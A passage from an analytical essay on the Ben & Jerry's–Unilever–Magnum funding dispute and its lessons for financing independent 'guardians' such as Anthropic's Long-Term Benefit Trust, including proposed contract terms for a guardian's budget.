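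The plaintiffs say Unilever never made the second $2.5 million payment because it considered some of Mittal's chosen recipients anti-Israel. Human Rights Watch was among her choices. They also say Unilever failed to make the agreed payments to Canaan Fair Trade. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports the alleged shortfalls as $2.5 million and $2 million.

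In March 2025 Unilever moved to replace the brand's chief executive, David Stever. The directors allege that Unilever was punishing him for cooperating with them, and that it gave them four days to respond to a decision it had already made. Unilever says that Stever resigned voluntarily. His departure became legally important because the owner later argued that only the chief executive or the owner itself could sue in the company's name.

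The plaintiffs expanded their complaint on April 4, 2025. Five days later, Unilever's finance chief for ice cream demanded an "expeditious" audit of the Foundation and threatened to withhold money the board had already approved. Unilever called the audit routine and independent. The Foundation agreed to it on the condition that the trustees could see the report.

While the accounting firm EY audited the Foundation, Unilever held back most of the Foundation's 2024 money, which was due in May 2025. EY finished on September 2, but Unilever refused to hand over the report, saying it was legally privileged. Press reports cited by the plaintiffs said that EY criticized some of the Foundation's controls but found no wrongdoing or ethical malpractice. The owner told the court that the audit revealed deficiencies. Outsiders cannot judge how serious these were without the report.

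The audit looks like pressure because of its timing, Unilever's control over it and the refusal to share the report. But Unilever also had a real issue to investigate, because the Foundation had made grants to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit where Mittal, a Foundation trustee, was the paid executive director. This is an obvious conflict of interest, and any funder could reasonably ask whether she disclosed it and stayed out of the decisions.

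Unilever and Magnum, the ice-cream business that Unilever was about to spin off, went well beyond this in October 2025. Their letter to the other directors made seven allegations against Mittal:

- She had drawn about $1.3 million in pay from the Oakland Institute, which received Foundation grants.
- She had let the Foundation support Palestinian rights groups without telling the trustees about Unilever's objections.
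- She had created a toxic working environment.
- She had wasted company resources, for example by obstructing changes to recipes.
- She had disclosed confidential information in the lawsuit.
- She had refused an interview with the auditors.
- She had not cooperated with a later investigation into her conduct.

The letter concluded that she was "ineligible" to remain a director.

The directors unanimously rejected all seven. They replied that the pay covered 13 years, or about $100,000 a year, and that the grants had paid for human-rights projects. They provided a 2017 message in which Mittal offered to return a grant check if Unilever's representative had any reservations. They said Mittal had been willing to answer the auditors in writing and that Unilever had not given a single example of an offensive remark. They also quoted Unilever's response to a news site that raised similar allegations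 about the grants in 2021, which Unilever had called "extreme personal slander". The 2021 response weakens Unilever's claim to have found something new, but it does not settle whether the Foundation handled the conflict of interest properly.

The plaintiffs also allege that Unilever offered Mittal a prominent role in a new nonprofit with millions of dollars if she resigned and the board dropped its suit, and said it would publish the allegations in Magnum's prospectus if she refused. Unilever says, in an account the directors' letter quotes in part, that it proposed a trust and suggested that Mittal could oversee applications for the trust's money. Both accounts add to the five methods above, because they show that a company can offer a guardian's members money or a position as well as threaten to take money away.

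### New rules and an empty board

Magnum separated from Unilever on December 6, 2025 and became the owner of Ben & Jerry's. A week later it told the Foundation that, following the audit, it no longer found the Foundation's activities and performance "reasonably acceptable". That phrase comes from clause 6.14(h), which allows the payments to stop on that ground.

The plaintiffs say Magnum would keep paying only if the Foundation accepted term limits for its trustees, barred Ben & Jerry's directors and managers from being trustees, and stopped trustees from criticizing Magnum. It gave the Foundation three days to agree. Many charities have term limits, and the rule against overlapping roles would have addressed a real problem. The ban on criticism is much harder to defend as financial oversight. The plaintiffs say Magnum also told the Foundation's president privately that it would pay nothing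 while Mittal remained a trustee.

Over the same few days Magnum rewrote the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's. The new rules limited independent directors to nine years, counting time already served, and required them to sign a new code of conduct. They also allowed the board to meet without any independent director if none was eligible. On December 15 Magnum told Mittal that she was no longer a director and gave two others until the end of the year. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported in January that six of the board's eight members had gone and that the two who remained had links to the owner. The term limit accounted for three of the six departures.

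Magnum maintains that it did not remove anyone. In its January court filing, summarized in ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle*, it argued that some directors had served too long and that others, including Mittal, had become ineligible through misconduct or breaches of policy. The merger agreement lets the owner refuse an ineligible director, but the grounds ConfectioneryNews lists from it, such as publicly disparaging the parent company, do not include long service. Magnum's case on term limits therefore depends on whether it could add grounds by changing the bylaws. Magnum says it could, as the shareholder, while the directors say a bylaw cannot revoke a contractual promise.

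The owner argues that its payments to the Foundation became discretionary after ten years. The Foundation replies that clause 6.14(h) does not contain the word "discretion", and that the word "reasonably" would have no purpose there if the owner could stop paying whenever it liked. It also argues that the agreement gives the owner no right to audit the Foundation.

The Foundation asked to join the lawsuit in December, and the court allowed it in March 2026. Its president, Liz Bankowski, said the case was about whether a corporation could weaponize a governance structure and withhold funding when its earlier commitments became inconvenient. According to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026), Magnum answered that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and ordinary corporate governance, and that it remained committed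 to funding the Foundation.

### The August 2026 ruling

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled on who could bring the claims, not on whether Unilever had censored anyone or whether the audit was a pretext.

The independent board had not signed the merger agreement, so its members had mostly sued in the name of Ben & Jerry's, which had signed it. Judge Castel held that they could not sue in the company's name. Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, quotes his finding that the agreement sets out the directors' powers "exhaustively" and that the right to sue for the company is not among them. Castel acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the agreement gives the board. The plaintiffs had warned that this reading would make the owner's promises illusory, because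 only the owner, or a chief executive it had appointed, could then enforce them.

The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. They can also sue on their own behalf over the settlement payments, because they were parties to the settlement. Unilever and Magnum had agreed that those claims could proceed for now. The Foundation's own three claims, which sought its yearly funding, do not seem to be among those that survived, so Castel apparently dismissed them.

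| Money in dispute | Amount | What the plaintiffs say happened | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation, 2024 allocation | Millions of dollars | Unilever held most of it from May 2025 until the audit ended | Claim apparently dismissed |
| Foundation, 2025 allocation | Not stated in the January brief; past payments averaged $2.8 million a year | The board approved it, but Magnum refused to pay unless the Foundation accepted its conditions | Claim apparently dismissed |
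| Second settlement donation | $2.5 million | Unilever objected to the recipients and did not pay | Continues |
| Palestinian almond farmers | $2 million | Unilever did not pay | Continues |

Magnum welcomed the decision. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported that within days Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the Foundation entirely. Ben Cohen, a co-founder of the brand, said that the company had appointed the directors improperly. A company spokesperson said the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the right governance under the merger agreement. If a new charity receives the money, the owner can say that it still funds good causes, even though the trustees who resisted it get nothing.

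Mittal separately sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, and both companies have asked the court to dismiss the case. In September Magnum called her conduct "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

### How much one case can prove

Whichever account of the dispute is right, the owner stopped paying a body that had relied on its money for two decades, and justified this with an audit that it had ordered and would not share. It did so under an agreement that experienced lawyers had written to protect the brand's independence. This shows that payment can become leverage even when a contract promises the money.

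The owner's motives are less certain. The sequence of events supports the plaintiffs' suspicion but does not prove it, because a company can honestly doubt a charity's controls and also welcome the pressure an audit puts on an opponent. If the remaining claims reach trial, the emails and the audit report may show which motive mattered more.

We can infer almost nothing from this case about how often companies attach conditions to a guardian's funding. People know about it because the directors refused to give way and sued. If a guardian quietly accepted a condition, there would be no court file. The long period without conflict before 2021 is just as hard to interpret. The board and Unilever may have mostly agreed, or the directors may have avoided subjects that would have started a fight.

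The pressure also failed to make the Foundation accept the conditions or the directors drop their suit. The Foundation refused and went to court. The owner got its way on the board by changing the rules on who could serve, rather than through its control over money.

More money would probably not have changed the August ruling either. Cohen told Fortune (2026) that his side faced an opponent with "all the money in the world for lawyers", and the Foundation described itself as a $6 million organization facing a $7 billion company. The imbalance was real, but the plaintiffs had lawyers and kept the case going for almost two years. They lost most of it because the contract did not let them sue. A $30 million contest reserve would have done little for those seven claims, but a sentence in the contract naming who could enforce the promises might have saved several of them.

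### The "Ben & Jerry's risk"

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, draw a very different lesson from the same history. In a 2026 paper, they argue that the danger is guardians who are too secure. Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk* summarizes the paper, and Fried explained its reasoning to Gioino.

The argument begins with the point that investors supply the money, but guardians who choose their own successors decide how much profit to give up for the mission. If a decision goes badly, the investors lose money and the guardians keep their seats. Fried said that the Ben & Jerry's directors "could do whatever they wanted", however much it hurt Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them.

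Fried and Reiter then cite the damage to Unilever, which lost almost $10 billion of market value very soon after the West Bank announcement. Gioino reports that its shares fell 8 percent in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, and that several states sold holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. The first-week fall is better evidence of the boycott's effect. The six-month figure probably overstates that effect because it runs into January 2022, when investors were also reacting to Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

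Fried and Reiter argue that the directors defeated their own purpose. They wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but ended up with a licensee that had permanent rights to sell there. Unilever then got rid of its ice-cream business. Fried and Reiter call this combination of harm to investors and harm to the mission "double trouble", according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026).

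They see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman came back, most of the directors left, and several safety researchers later left too. Fried's point is that a board worried about safety ended up with less influence over it. He does not say that the directors were bad people or that they were wrong about Altman.

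Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of investors can end the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role, a power Fried calls a kill switch. He expects that if investors strongly oppose a plan, "the guardians will back off". Fried and Reiter accept that the kill switch may make the guardians less effective on safety. Fried adds that nobody has yet tested the arrangement under pressure.

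Three companies are a small sample, and the Ben & Jerry's dispute supports more than one conclusion. The directors' 2021 decision failed because Unilever could sell the Israeli rights without their consent, and four years later Magnum could rewrite the rules and remove directors. The board was therefore less insulated from its owners than the argument assumes. A supporter of strong guardians could say the mission suffered because the board's powers were too easy to get around. Nobody knows what would have happened if Unilever had been unable to make the sale, so the case doesn't settle the question. Unilever's losses might have grown, or the boycott might have faded.

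### Secure money or broad powers?

Even if Fried and Reiter are right, their argument applies more strongly to a guardian's powers than to its budget. The West Bank decision cost the board almost nothing, and its effect came from the board's authority over the brand. A poor guardian with a veto over a valuable product can harm investors much more than a rich one that can only read documents and publish a report.

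The routine budget may even reduce the risk. Guardians who can pay for analysts and legal advice are more likely to learn, before they act, that the company could sell the disputed business or that most of the staff would leave with the chief executive. They might still go ahead, but with a better idea of the consequences.

The contest reserve is a harder case because a guardian with $30 million can keep a dispute going long after one without savings would have settled, which prolongs the damage if the guardian is wrong. An investor who accepts the Ben & Jerry's risk could reasonably support the $8 million routine budget but object to the reserve, or insist that the guardian spend it only on enforcing specific rights.

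Fried's kill switch and a company's control over payments both encourage guardians to back off, but different people control them. Ending Anthropic's Trust takes a large majority of investors, who have to act openly. Delaying a payment may take only one executive, perhaps the one under investigation, and few investors would hear about it. The delay also disrupts all of the guardian's work, including the reading and testing that no investor has complained about. A removal vote with a known threshold is a much better way for investors to stop a reckless guardian than delaying payments.

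The guardian could still waste its money or spend it on its friends. The company can address this with an audit that gives management no control over the spending. The two sides would agree on the auditor and the scope in advance, and the audit would happen every year, so that nobody could start one in the middle of a lawsuit. Both sides would receive the report. The auditor could check the lawyers' invoices without showing management what the lawyers were working on. There is also experimental evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report.

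The company would keep paying during the audit. If the auditor found that the model guardian had given $200,000 to a charity run by one of its members, the guardian would have to recover or repay that sum and deal with the member under its conflict-of-interest rules. The company would still pay the rest of the $8 million on time.

Such an audit would need to cover conflicts of interest as well as the accounts. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it already had an independent financial audit every year and that none had found misuse of funds, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation takes legal action to protect its independence*. But a financial audit mainly checks whether the accounts are accurate. It could confirm that a grant reached the Oakland Institute without checking whether Mittal should have had any part in approving it. If an auditor trusted by both sides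 had examined that question each year, Unilever would have had less reason to order its own investigation in 2025 and a weaker excuse for withholding the money.

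## Writing a company's promise to pay, with Anthropic's trust as the example

The owner of Ben & Jerry's withheld payments under an agreement that left room to argue about how long the duty to pay lasted, who judged the recipient and who could sue. A company and its guardian can settle these points, along with the amount and the payment date, before a dispute arises. Leases and loan agreements already contain much of the wording they need.

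The promise has to be a contract, because courts generally don't enforce a bare promise of a gift. The contract should state what the guardian gives in return, such as a review of each major release. The guardian should also sign it or, if the guardian is a trust, its trustees should.

### How much the company pays

A fixed sum is the easiest promise to enforce. If the company owes the model guardian $8 million on January 2 and pays $6 million, a judge needs little more than a bank statement to confirm the shortfall. But a fixed sum loses value to inflation. At 3 percent a year, $8 million will buy in ten years what about $6 million buys today.

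Linking the sum to consumer prices would solve part of the problem by raising the payment to about $10.8 million after ten years. But 60 percent of the model guardian's budget pays its members, staff and outside lawyers, whose rates may rise faster than consumer prices. If the guardian's costs rose by 5 percent a year, it would need $13 million by then and be more than $2 million short. A general wage index would track its costs more closely but could still miss a surge in AI researchers' pay. The contract can deal with this by having an outside accountant recalculate the budget every five years, with the indexed sum as a minimum.

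A share of revenue would track the company's growth, perhaps too closely. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. A guardian with a right to 0.012 percent of revenue would have received about $2 million for that quarter, which matches the model guardian's budget, but only $1.4 million for the quarter before, though its work would hardly have changed. The guardian would also gain from every extra sale, including sales of a product it ought to hold back, which would partly defeat the purpose of barring its members from owning stock.

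A formula based on workload avoids this. The model guardian's $1.5 million for testing covers four releases a year, or $375,000 each. The company could pay $8 million a year, plus $375,000 for each release after the fourth, so it would pay $9.5 million in a year with eight releases. The contract would then have to define a major release so that the company can't avoid paying by calling a new model an update. The definition could be based on the computing power used in training, or on whatever triggers a full round of safety tests under the company's own policy.

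A promise to cover "reasonable expenses" is the most flexible, but it needs a minimum because the company could otherwise offer almost nothing. A minimum of $6.2 million would pay for everything in the model guardian's budget except independent testing and the search for directors and members.

### When it pays, and who judges the cost

Reimbursement lets the company see what it is paying for, but the guardian has to pay the bills first. In a serious dispute, the model guardian spends about $1.9 million a month. If the company took 60 days to pay each invoice, the guardian would need $3.8 million of its own to keep operating.

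Paying for each year in advance solves that problem in January, but the money is nearly gone by December. A company that expected an awkward inquiry in the autumn could wait for the money to run low. If the company instead pays each January for the following year, the guardian always has at least a year's budget. At 5 percent interest, paying $8 million one year early costs the company $400,000 annually.

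The contest reserve is harder to promise because the guardian won't need it in most years. If the company agrees to pay on demand once a dispute begins, its largest payment falls due when it has the most reason to refuse. A standby letter of credit can avoid this problem. A bank promises to pay the guardian on receiving a specified document, such as a certificate signed by three of the guardian's five members, and then collects the money from the company. At an assumed fee of 1 percent, a $30 million letter would cost the company $300,000 a year. These letters often run for a year at a time, so the guardian must be able to draw the full amount if the bank declines to renew.

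Most contracts will also need someone to decide whether a cost is reasonable. If management decides, it controls the guardian's budget. The guardian would judge its own spending leniently, and a lawsuit over a $50,000 invoice could cost more than the invoice. A neutral reviewer chosen by both sides before any dispute seems the best option. Bankruptcy courts in the United States sometimes appoint fee examiners to check lawyers' bills in large cases, so people with the right experience exist.

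The company should pay first and object afterwards. If it challenges a $200,000 bill and the reviewer agrees, the guardian's next payment falls by $200,000. The contract can limit such deductions to, say, 5 percent of the yearly budget, so that repeated objections can't halt the guardian's work. If the contract lets the company refuse only "clearly unreasonable" costs, its objections are much harder to prove than under a promise to cover "reasonable" costs, which lets it argue about nearly every item.

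### Paying while the two sides fight

Companies that lease aircraft or heavy machinery often sign a hell-or-high-water clause, which requires them to keep paying rent even if the equipment breaks down and to pursue any complaint separately. A guardian needs the same rule, so that the company could not suspend payment because of an audit, an alleged breach or a lawsuit, or deduct money it believed the guardian owed it.

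Interest on late payments may not be enough to make the company pay on time. At 12 percent a year, paying $2 million three months late costs the company $60,000, which it may think is worth paying for the delay. A stronger term would make the next full year's payment due immediately once a payment is 15 days late. Courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that punish one party instead of compensating the other, but this term only brings forward money the company already owes, which should make a court more likely to enforce it.

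The two sides may also disagree about who the guardian is. The company could declare three of the model guardian's five members ineligible, appoint replacements, pay the new group and claim that it had kept its promise. To prevent this, the contract can keep the money with the members who held office before the disagreement until a court rules on it.

### Duration, sales and listings

If a contract has no end date, a court may decide that either side can end it on reasonable notice. But a company may not want to promise money forever. A fair compromise is a rolling five-year term that extends by a year each January unless the company has given notice. A company that wanted to stop would still owe the model guardian $40 million over five years, and everyone would have a long warning.

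A sale can separate the promise from the business. In a merger, the surviving company normally inherits the other's contracts, but a buyer that purchases only the assets takes on only the obligations it agrees to. An AI developer could sell its models and move its researchers to the buyer, leaving the guardian with a valid claim against an empty company. A spin-off carries the same risk. The contract should forbid the company from transferring its main models or brand unless the recipient signs the same promise, and should keep the seller liable if the recipient doesn't pay.

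A stock-market listing leaves most contracts in force, but companies usually rewrite their certificate of incorporation when they list. A funding promise that appears only in the certificate could be dropped from the new version. A separate contract is safer unless it ends automatically at the listing, as agreements with early investors often do.

### Amendment, standing and insolvency

A promise is weak if the company can change it alone, so any reduction in funding should require the guardian's consent. Investors may reasonably want a way to overrule a guardian that has become reckless, and they can have one if their vote to cut the funding takes effect only after two years. The delay lets the guardian finish the case it has begun and keeps the company from using a cut as leverage in a current dispute.

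The contract must also name who can enforce it. It should name the guardian first and let each member sue as well, in case the others resign or the company claims that the guardian has no valid majority. A third enforcer outside the guardian and the company, such as a named nonprofit, would help if every seat were empty. Delaware law has a fast procedure in the Court of Chancery to decide whether a company must advance legal costs to directors and officers. A guardian's members may not be directors or officers, so their contract should provide for fast arbitration or an expedited hearing.

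Careful wording protects the guardian least against the company's insolvency. An ordinary promise to pay makes the guardian an unsecured creditor, so lenders with collateral are paid first and the guardian shares what remains with suppliers and others. If unsecured creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, an $8 million claim brings in $1.6 million, possibly years late. A company reorganizing in bankruptcy can also abandon a continuing contract and leave the guardian with a claim for damages.

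AI developers have unusually large obligations. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The company had plenty of cash for the moment, since it expected to keep about $117 billion from its offering and a private share sale. But if demand for AI fell sharply, an unsecured guardian would compete for payment with some of the world's largest suppliers, just when the company had strong commercial reasons to cut corners on safety. A letter of credit helps here too, because the bank has to pay even if the company is bankrupt.

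### What the company can fairly ask for

A company that gives up control over payment deserves some protection against waste. It can limit the money to the guardian's stated job and rule out political campaigns, help for competitors and grants to members' own organizations. The list of permitted uses should include publishing criticism of the company and suing it. Otherwise the company could argue that suing it is outside the guardian's purpose.

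An annual outside audit, on terms agreed in advance, addresses most of the remaining worry about misuse. A cap on routine spending also limits the guardian's growth. Without one, a guardian entitled to its reasonable costs could expand from ten staff to forty and justify each hire separately.

The cap needs a rule for unspent money. If the guardian has to return all of it at the end of the year, it will find things to buy before then, but if it can keep everything, it may build up a large fund that nobody intended. The model guardian could carry over up to $2 million, a quarter of its budget, and subtract anything above that from the next payment. The cap should not apply to the contest reserve, which has its own limit of $30 million.

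### What Anthropic has promised its Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets no income from its Class T stock (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The Trust also cannot simply draw on the Public Benefit Fund, which is Anthropic's wholly owned subsidiary, according to the company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

The Trust's designers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that the trustees and Anthropic had signed an agreement on access to information and resources. The trustees may request whatever is "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse on certain grounds, including "clearly unreasonable expense or effort that manifestly exceeds the benefit" to the Trust.

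That standard favors the trustees. An expense isn't clearly unreasonable just because it is large or because management thinks it unnecessary. If the trustees wanted the $675,000 that the model guardian spends on outside researchers, Anthropic might object that its own staff had run similar tests. But a second opinion from people the company doesn't employ has obvious value to a guardian, and Anthropic would struggle to show that the cost clearly exceeded that value.

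The agreement looks weaker when the trustees want to oppose the company. They have to ask for the money, so Anthropic learns what they are planning. "Resources" could mean cash, but it could also mean Anthropic employees' time or the use of the company's computers. If the trustees asked for $2.8 million to seek an injunction against a release, the company would probably see little benefit in that. The lawyers' account gives no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

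Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers are much more exact. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract under which the chipmaker Broadcom accepts notes in place of quarterly rent for equipment. The contract caps the notes at $42 billion, sets interest at 9 percent, or 13 percent for notes issued during a "Breach Period", and forbids paying out any of the money in cash. Zinner reports that AMD, another chipmaker, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as its chips reached set milestones. A guardian's budget is much smaller, and a few lines giving an amount, a date and a consequence for missing that date would be enough to cover it.

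Outsiders could not check the Trust's own rules until just before the listing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on October 22 that the rules had not been disclosed. Anthropic filed its S-1 four days later with 33 exhibits. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements together as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, but lists no separate agreement on information and resources. The filing may therefore omit the contract that matters most for the Trust's money, although the trust agreement could repeat its terms.

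The table compares the Trust's known terms with the choices above. A term marked "Not established" may still be in the filed trust agreement.

| Choice | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|
| Fixed sum or formula | The 2023 accounts give neither. The trustees may request what is reasonably appropriate. |
| Indexation and minimum | Not established |
| Advance payment or reimbursement | Not established |
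| Trustees' pay and their own lawyers | Not established |
| Who judges a cost | The company may refuse clearly unreasonable expense. Who settles a disagreement is not established. |
| Payment during a dispute | Not established |
| Duration and survival through a sale | Not established, though the Trust gets advance notice of some major transfers |
| Amendment | On the 2023 terms, the trustees together with the stockholders, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders alone |
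| Standing | The trustees are parties to the agreement on resources. The company and some long-term stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. |
| Rank in insolvency | Not established. Without security, the Trust would be an ordinary creditor. |
| Audit and spending cap | Not established |

Anthropic's trustees have an advantage because they signed the agreement on resources, so they should be able to sue over it unless one of its terms prevents them. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lost most of their case because they had not signed the merger agreement and could not sue in the company's name.

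### Getting money through the board

The Trust may not need to sue, because it elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Zinner reports that it has had this right since February 2026. If the finance department refused to pay for an outside test, the trustees could take the matter to the directors and eventually replace those who supported the refusal. Meta's Oversight Board could not do this, because it has no say over Meta's directors.

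This is a slow way to get an invoice paid, however, because directors owe duties to the company and have to use their own judgment. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they cannot order a payment themselves. Zinner's chart of the final prospectus shows that one of their four board seats carries an additional approval requirement.

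Vacancies weaken the majority further. In early October, loops reported that one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors from the Trust and three from other stockholders. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A guardian that can't afford a search firm may lose its majority in the same way, although nothing suggests that money caused this delay.

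Anthropic's management also learns about prospective trustees before they are chosen. The trustees choose new colleagues by majority vote, but Zinner reports that they must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is on that committee, according to KSL. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors there, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company". The notice gives a senior executive time to object to a candidate, but not the power to veto one.

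### Who can change or end the Trust after the listing

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only one was for sale in the offering (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
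| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The 2023 account by the Trust's lawyers described three ways to make important changes to the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the company's directors, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. The trustees could also agree on a change with the stockholders, or a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees. If those terms still apply, the trustees and directors have not been able to make such changes by themselves since February 2026.

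Jesse Fried calls the supermajority a kill switch. When Fortune (2026) reported his argument in June, it described the switch as belonging to Anthropic's investors. The founders' Class F share may have changed that. If that share counts in the vote, all the Class A holders together have less than half the votes, and no group of outside investors can end the Trust without the founders.

The founders would still need allies. If the threshold were two-thirds of the general vote, they would need about a third of the Class A votes, and if it were 85 percent, they would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes. These thresholds are illustrations, because neither the actual figure nor the role of each class in the vote is established. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders need the employees to overrule the Trust, which suggests that Class E stock plays a part in the vote.

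Employees could protect the Trust if they cared more about the mission than about the share price, but they may not. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with him. Employees also lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, according to Rijo. Someone who left for a competitor in protest at a safety decision would therefore have no say in the Trust's future.

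Amazon and Google have less influence over Anthropic than their investments suggest. Zinner reports that they own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, but their Class N shares don't vote on general matters. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reported in 2024 that neither company would count toward a supermajority. According to the S-1, Class N shares will generally convert to Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so a large sale by either company would create new votes.

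The founders' control could also weaken. Popular AI reports that if most of the continuing founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes generally follow the pattern of the Class A votes, which would let the public investors decide. The Class F share disappears once most of the founders have gone, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

According to the lawyers, the same process governs major amendments to the Trust's agreement, Anthropic's certificate and the main contracts between the two. The agreement on resources is presumably one of those contracts. If so, whoever can gather the votes to abolish the Trust can also keep it and cut its funding. That might be more tempting, because abolishing the Trust would be a public admission that the experiment had ended, while a change to its expenses might seem routine.

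A contract can't protect the Trust's funding if the voters it is meant to restrain can change it immediately. The trustees would be safer with a separate funding agreement that delayed any cut until two years after the vote, so they would still have money to pay lawyers to challenge a vote they thought improper. The company would also owe them a final payment for insurance and legal defense even if the Trust ended, so they wouldn't have to choose between protecting the mission and protecting their own savings in the Trust's last months.

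### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic presented the Trust in 2023 as an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. It wanted the Trust to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but it also wanted someone to be able to repair the structure, because new structures rarely work perfectly the first time. It therefore included the supermajority route, with a threshold that rises as the Trust gains power.

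This is a reasonable argument for being able to amend the Trust's powers, but a less convincing one for being able to amend its budget. The company may be stuck with a badly designed voting rule for years, but overpaying a guardian by $2 million a year would hardly affect a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic could make the money hard to take away and still be free to experiment with everything else.

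The open-ended promise of resources lets the trustees ask for more as the work grows, without renegotiating. Nobody knew in 2023 what a guardian of an AI company would need, and a fixed sum chosen then might be far too small now. The trustees could still request more if the promise included a guaranteed minimum.

Critics have mostly attacked the Trust's powers and secrecy and said little about its budget. An earlier passage of the 2024 post objected that stockholders might be able to overrule the Trust on terms nobody outside could read. The right of the company and its stockholders to enforce the trust agreement also looked like a possible loophole. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports an independent person's view that such a right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. That is probably legally correct, since a purpose trust needs someone to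 enforce it. But if the company or stockholders used the right to bring even a weak claim, the trustees would have to pay for a defense.

*What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a harsher judgment from a critic, who describes the Trust and board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The listing has changed how much weight each of these complaints carries. The founders' majority makes outside investors less of a threat but leaves the Trust more exposed to the people who run the company. The Trust's majority on the board gives it substantial power, at least while its seats are full.

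Anthropic has answered part of the complaint about secrecy by filing the trust agreement, as loops had urged. Publishing the agreement on resources would answer more of it. The Oversight Board (2026) has published the trust agreement behind its funding, including the trustees' investment powers, and a budget clause for Anthropic's trustees is not obviously more sensitive than that.

### A model clause

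The following terms would suit the model guardian. A lawyer would need to add definitions and adapt them to the company's other agreements.

1. **Routine budget.** Each January the Company will pay the Guardian $8 million for the following calendar year. On signing, it will also pay for the current year and any part of the next that this leaves uncovered. The sum will rise with consumer prices, and the Company will add $375,000 for each major release after the fourth in a year. An independent accountant will review the sum every five years and may not reduce it.
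2. **Contest reserve.** The Company will maintain a bank letter of credit for $30 million. The Guardian may draw on it for a serious dispute by presenting a certificate signed by a majority of its members, or if the bank declines to renew it.
3. **Use.** The Guardian may spend the money only on its stated job, which includes criticizing the Company in public and taking it to court. It may carry over up to $2 million of its routine budget each year.
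4. **Disputes.** The Company will pay in full and on time during any audit, disagreement or lawsuit. If the two sides disagree about who belongs to the Guardian, the members who held office beforehand will control the money until a court decides.
5. **Checks.** An auditor whom both sides have chosen will report to both every year. The Company may ask the neutral reviewer to order repayment of a clearly unreasonable cost, but only after paying it.
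6. **Duration.** This promise lasts five years and grows by one year each January unless the Company has given notice. It binds anyone who acquires the Company or its main models.
7. **Changes.** Only the Guardian's consent, or a stockholder vote sufficient to end the Guardian, can reduce these payments. A reduction by stockholder vote takes effect two years later.
8. **Enforcement.** The Guardian, each of its members and a named outside nonprofit may enforce this promise, and the Company will advance their legal costs.

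## Paying in advance: fixed-term trusts and endowments

A guardian with a strong contract still has to wait for each payment and sue if one doesn't arrive. If the company pays in advance, the guardian already holds the money when a disagreement starts. The company can pay for a few years at once through a fixed-term trust, or it can provide an endowment, which is invested capital meant to pay a budget indefinitely from its returns. The model guardian would need about $40 million for a five-year trust or about $200 million for an endowment.

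### How an irrevocable trust works

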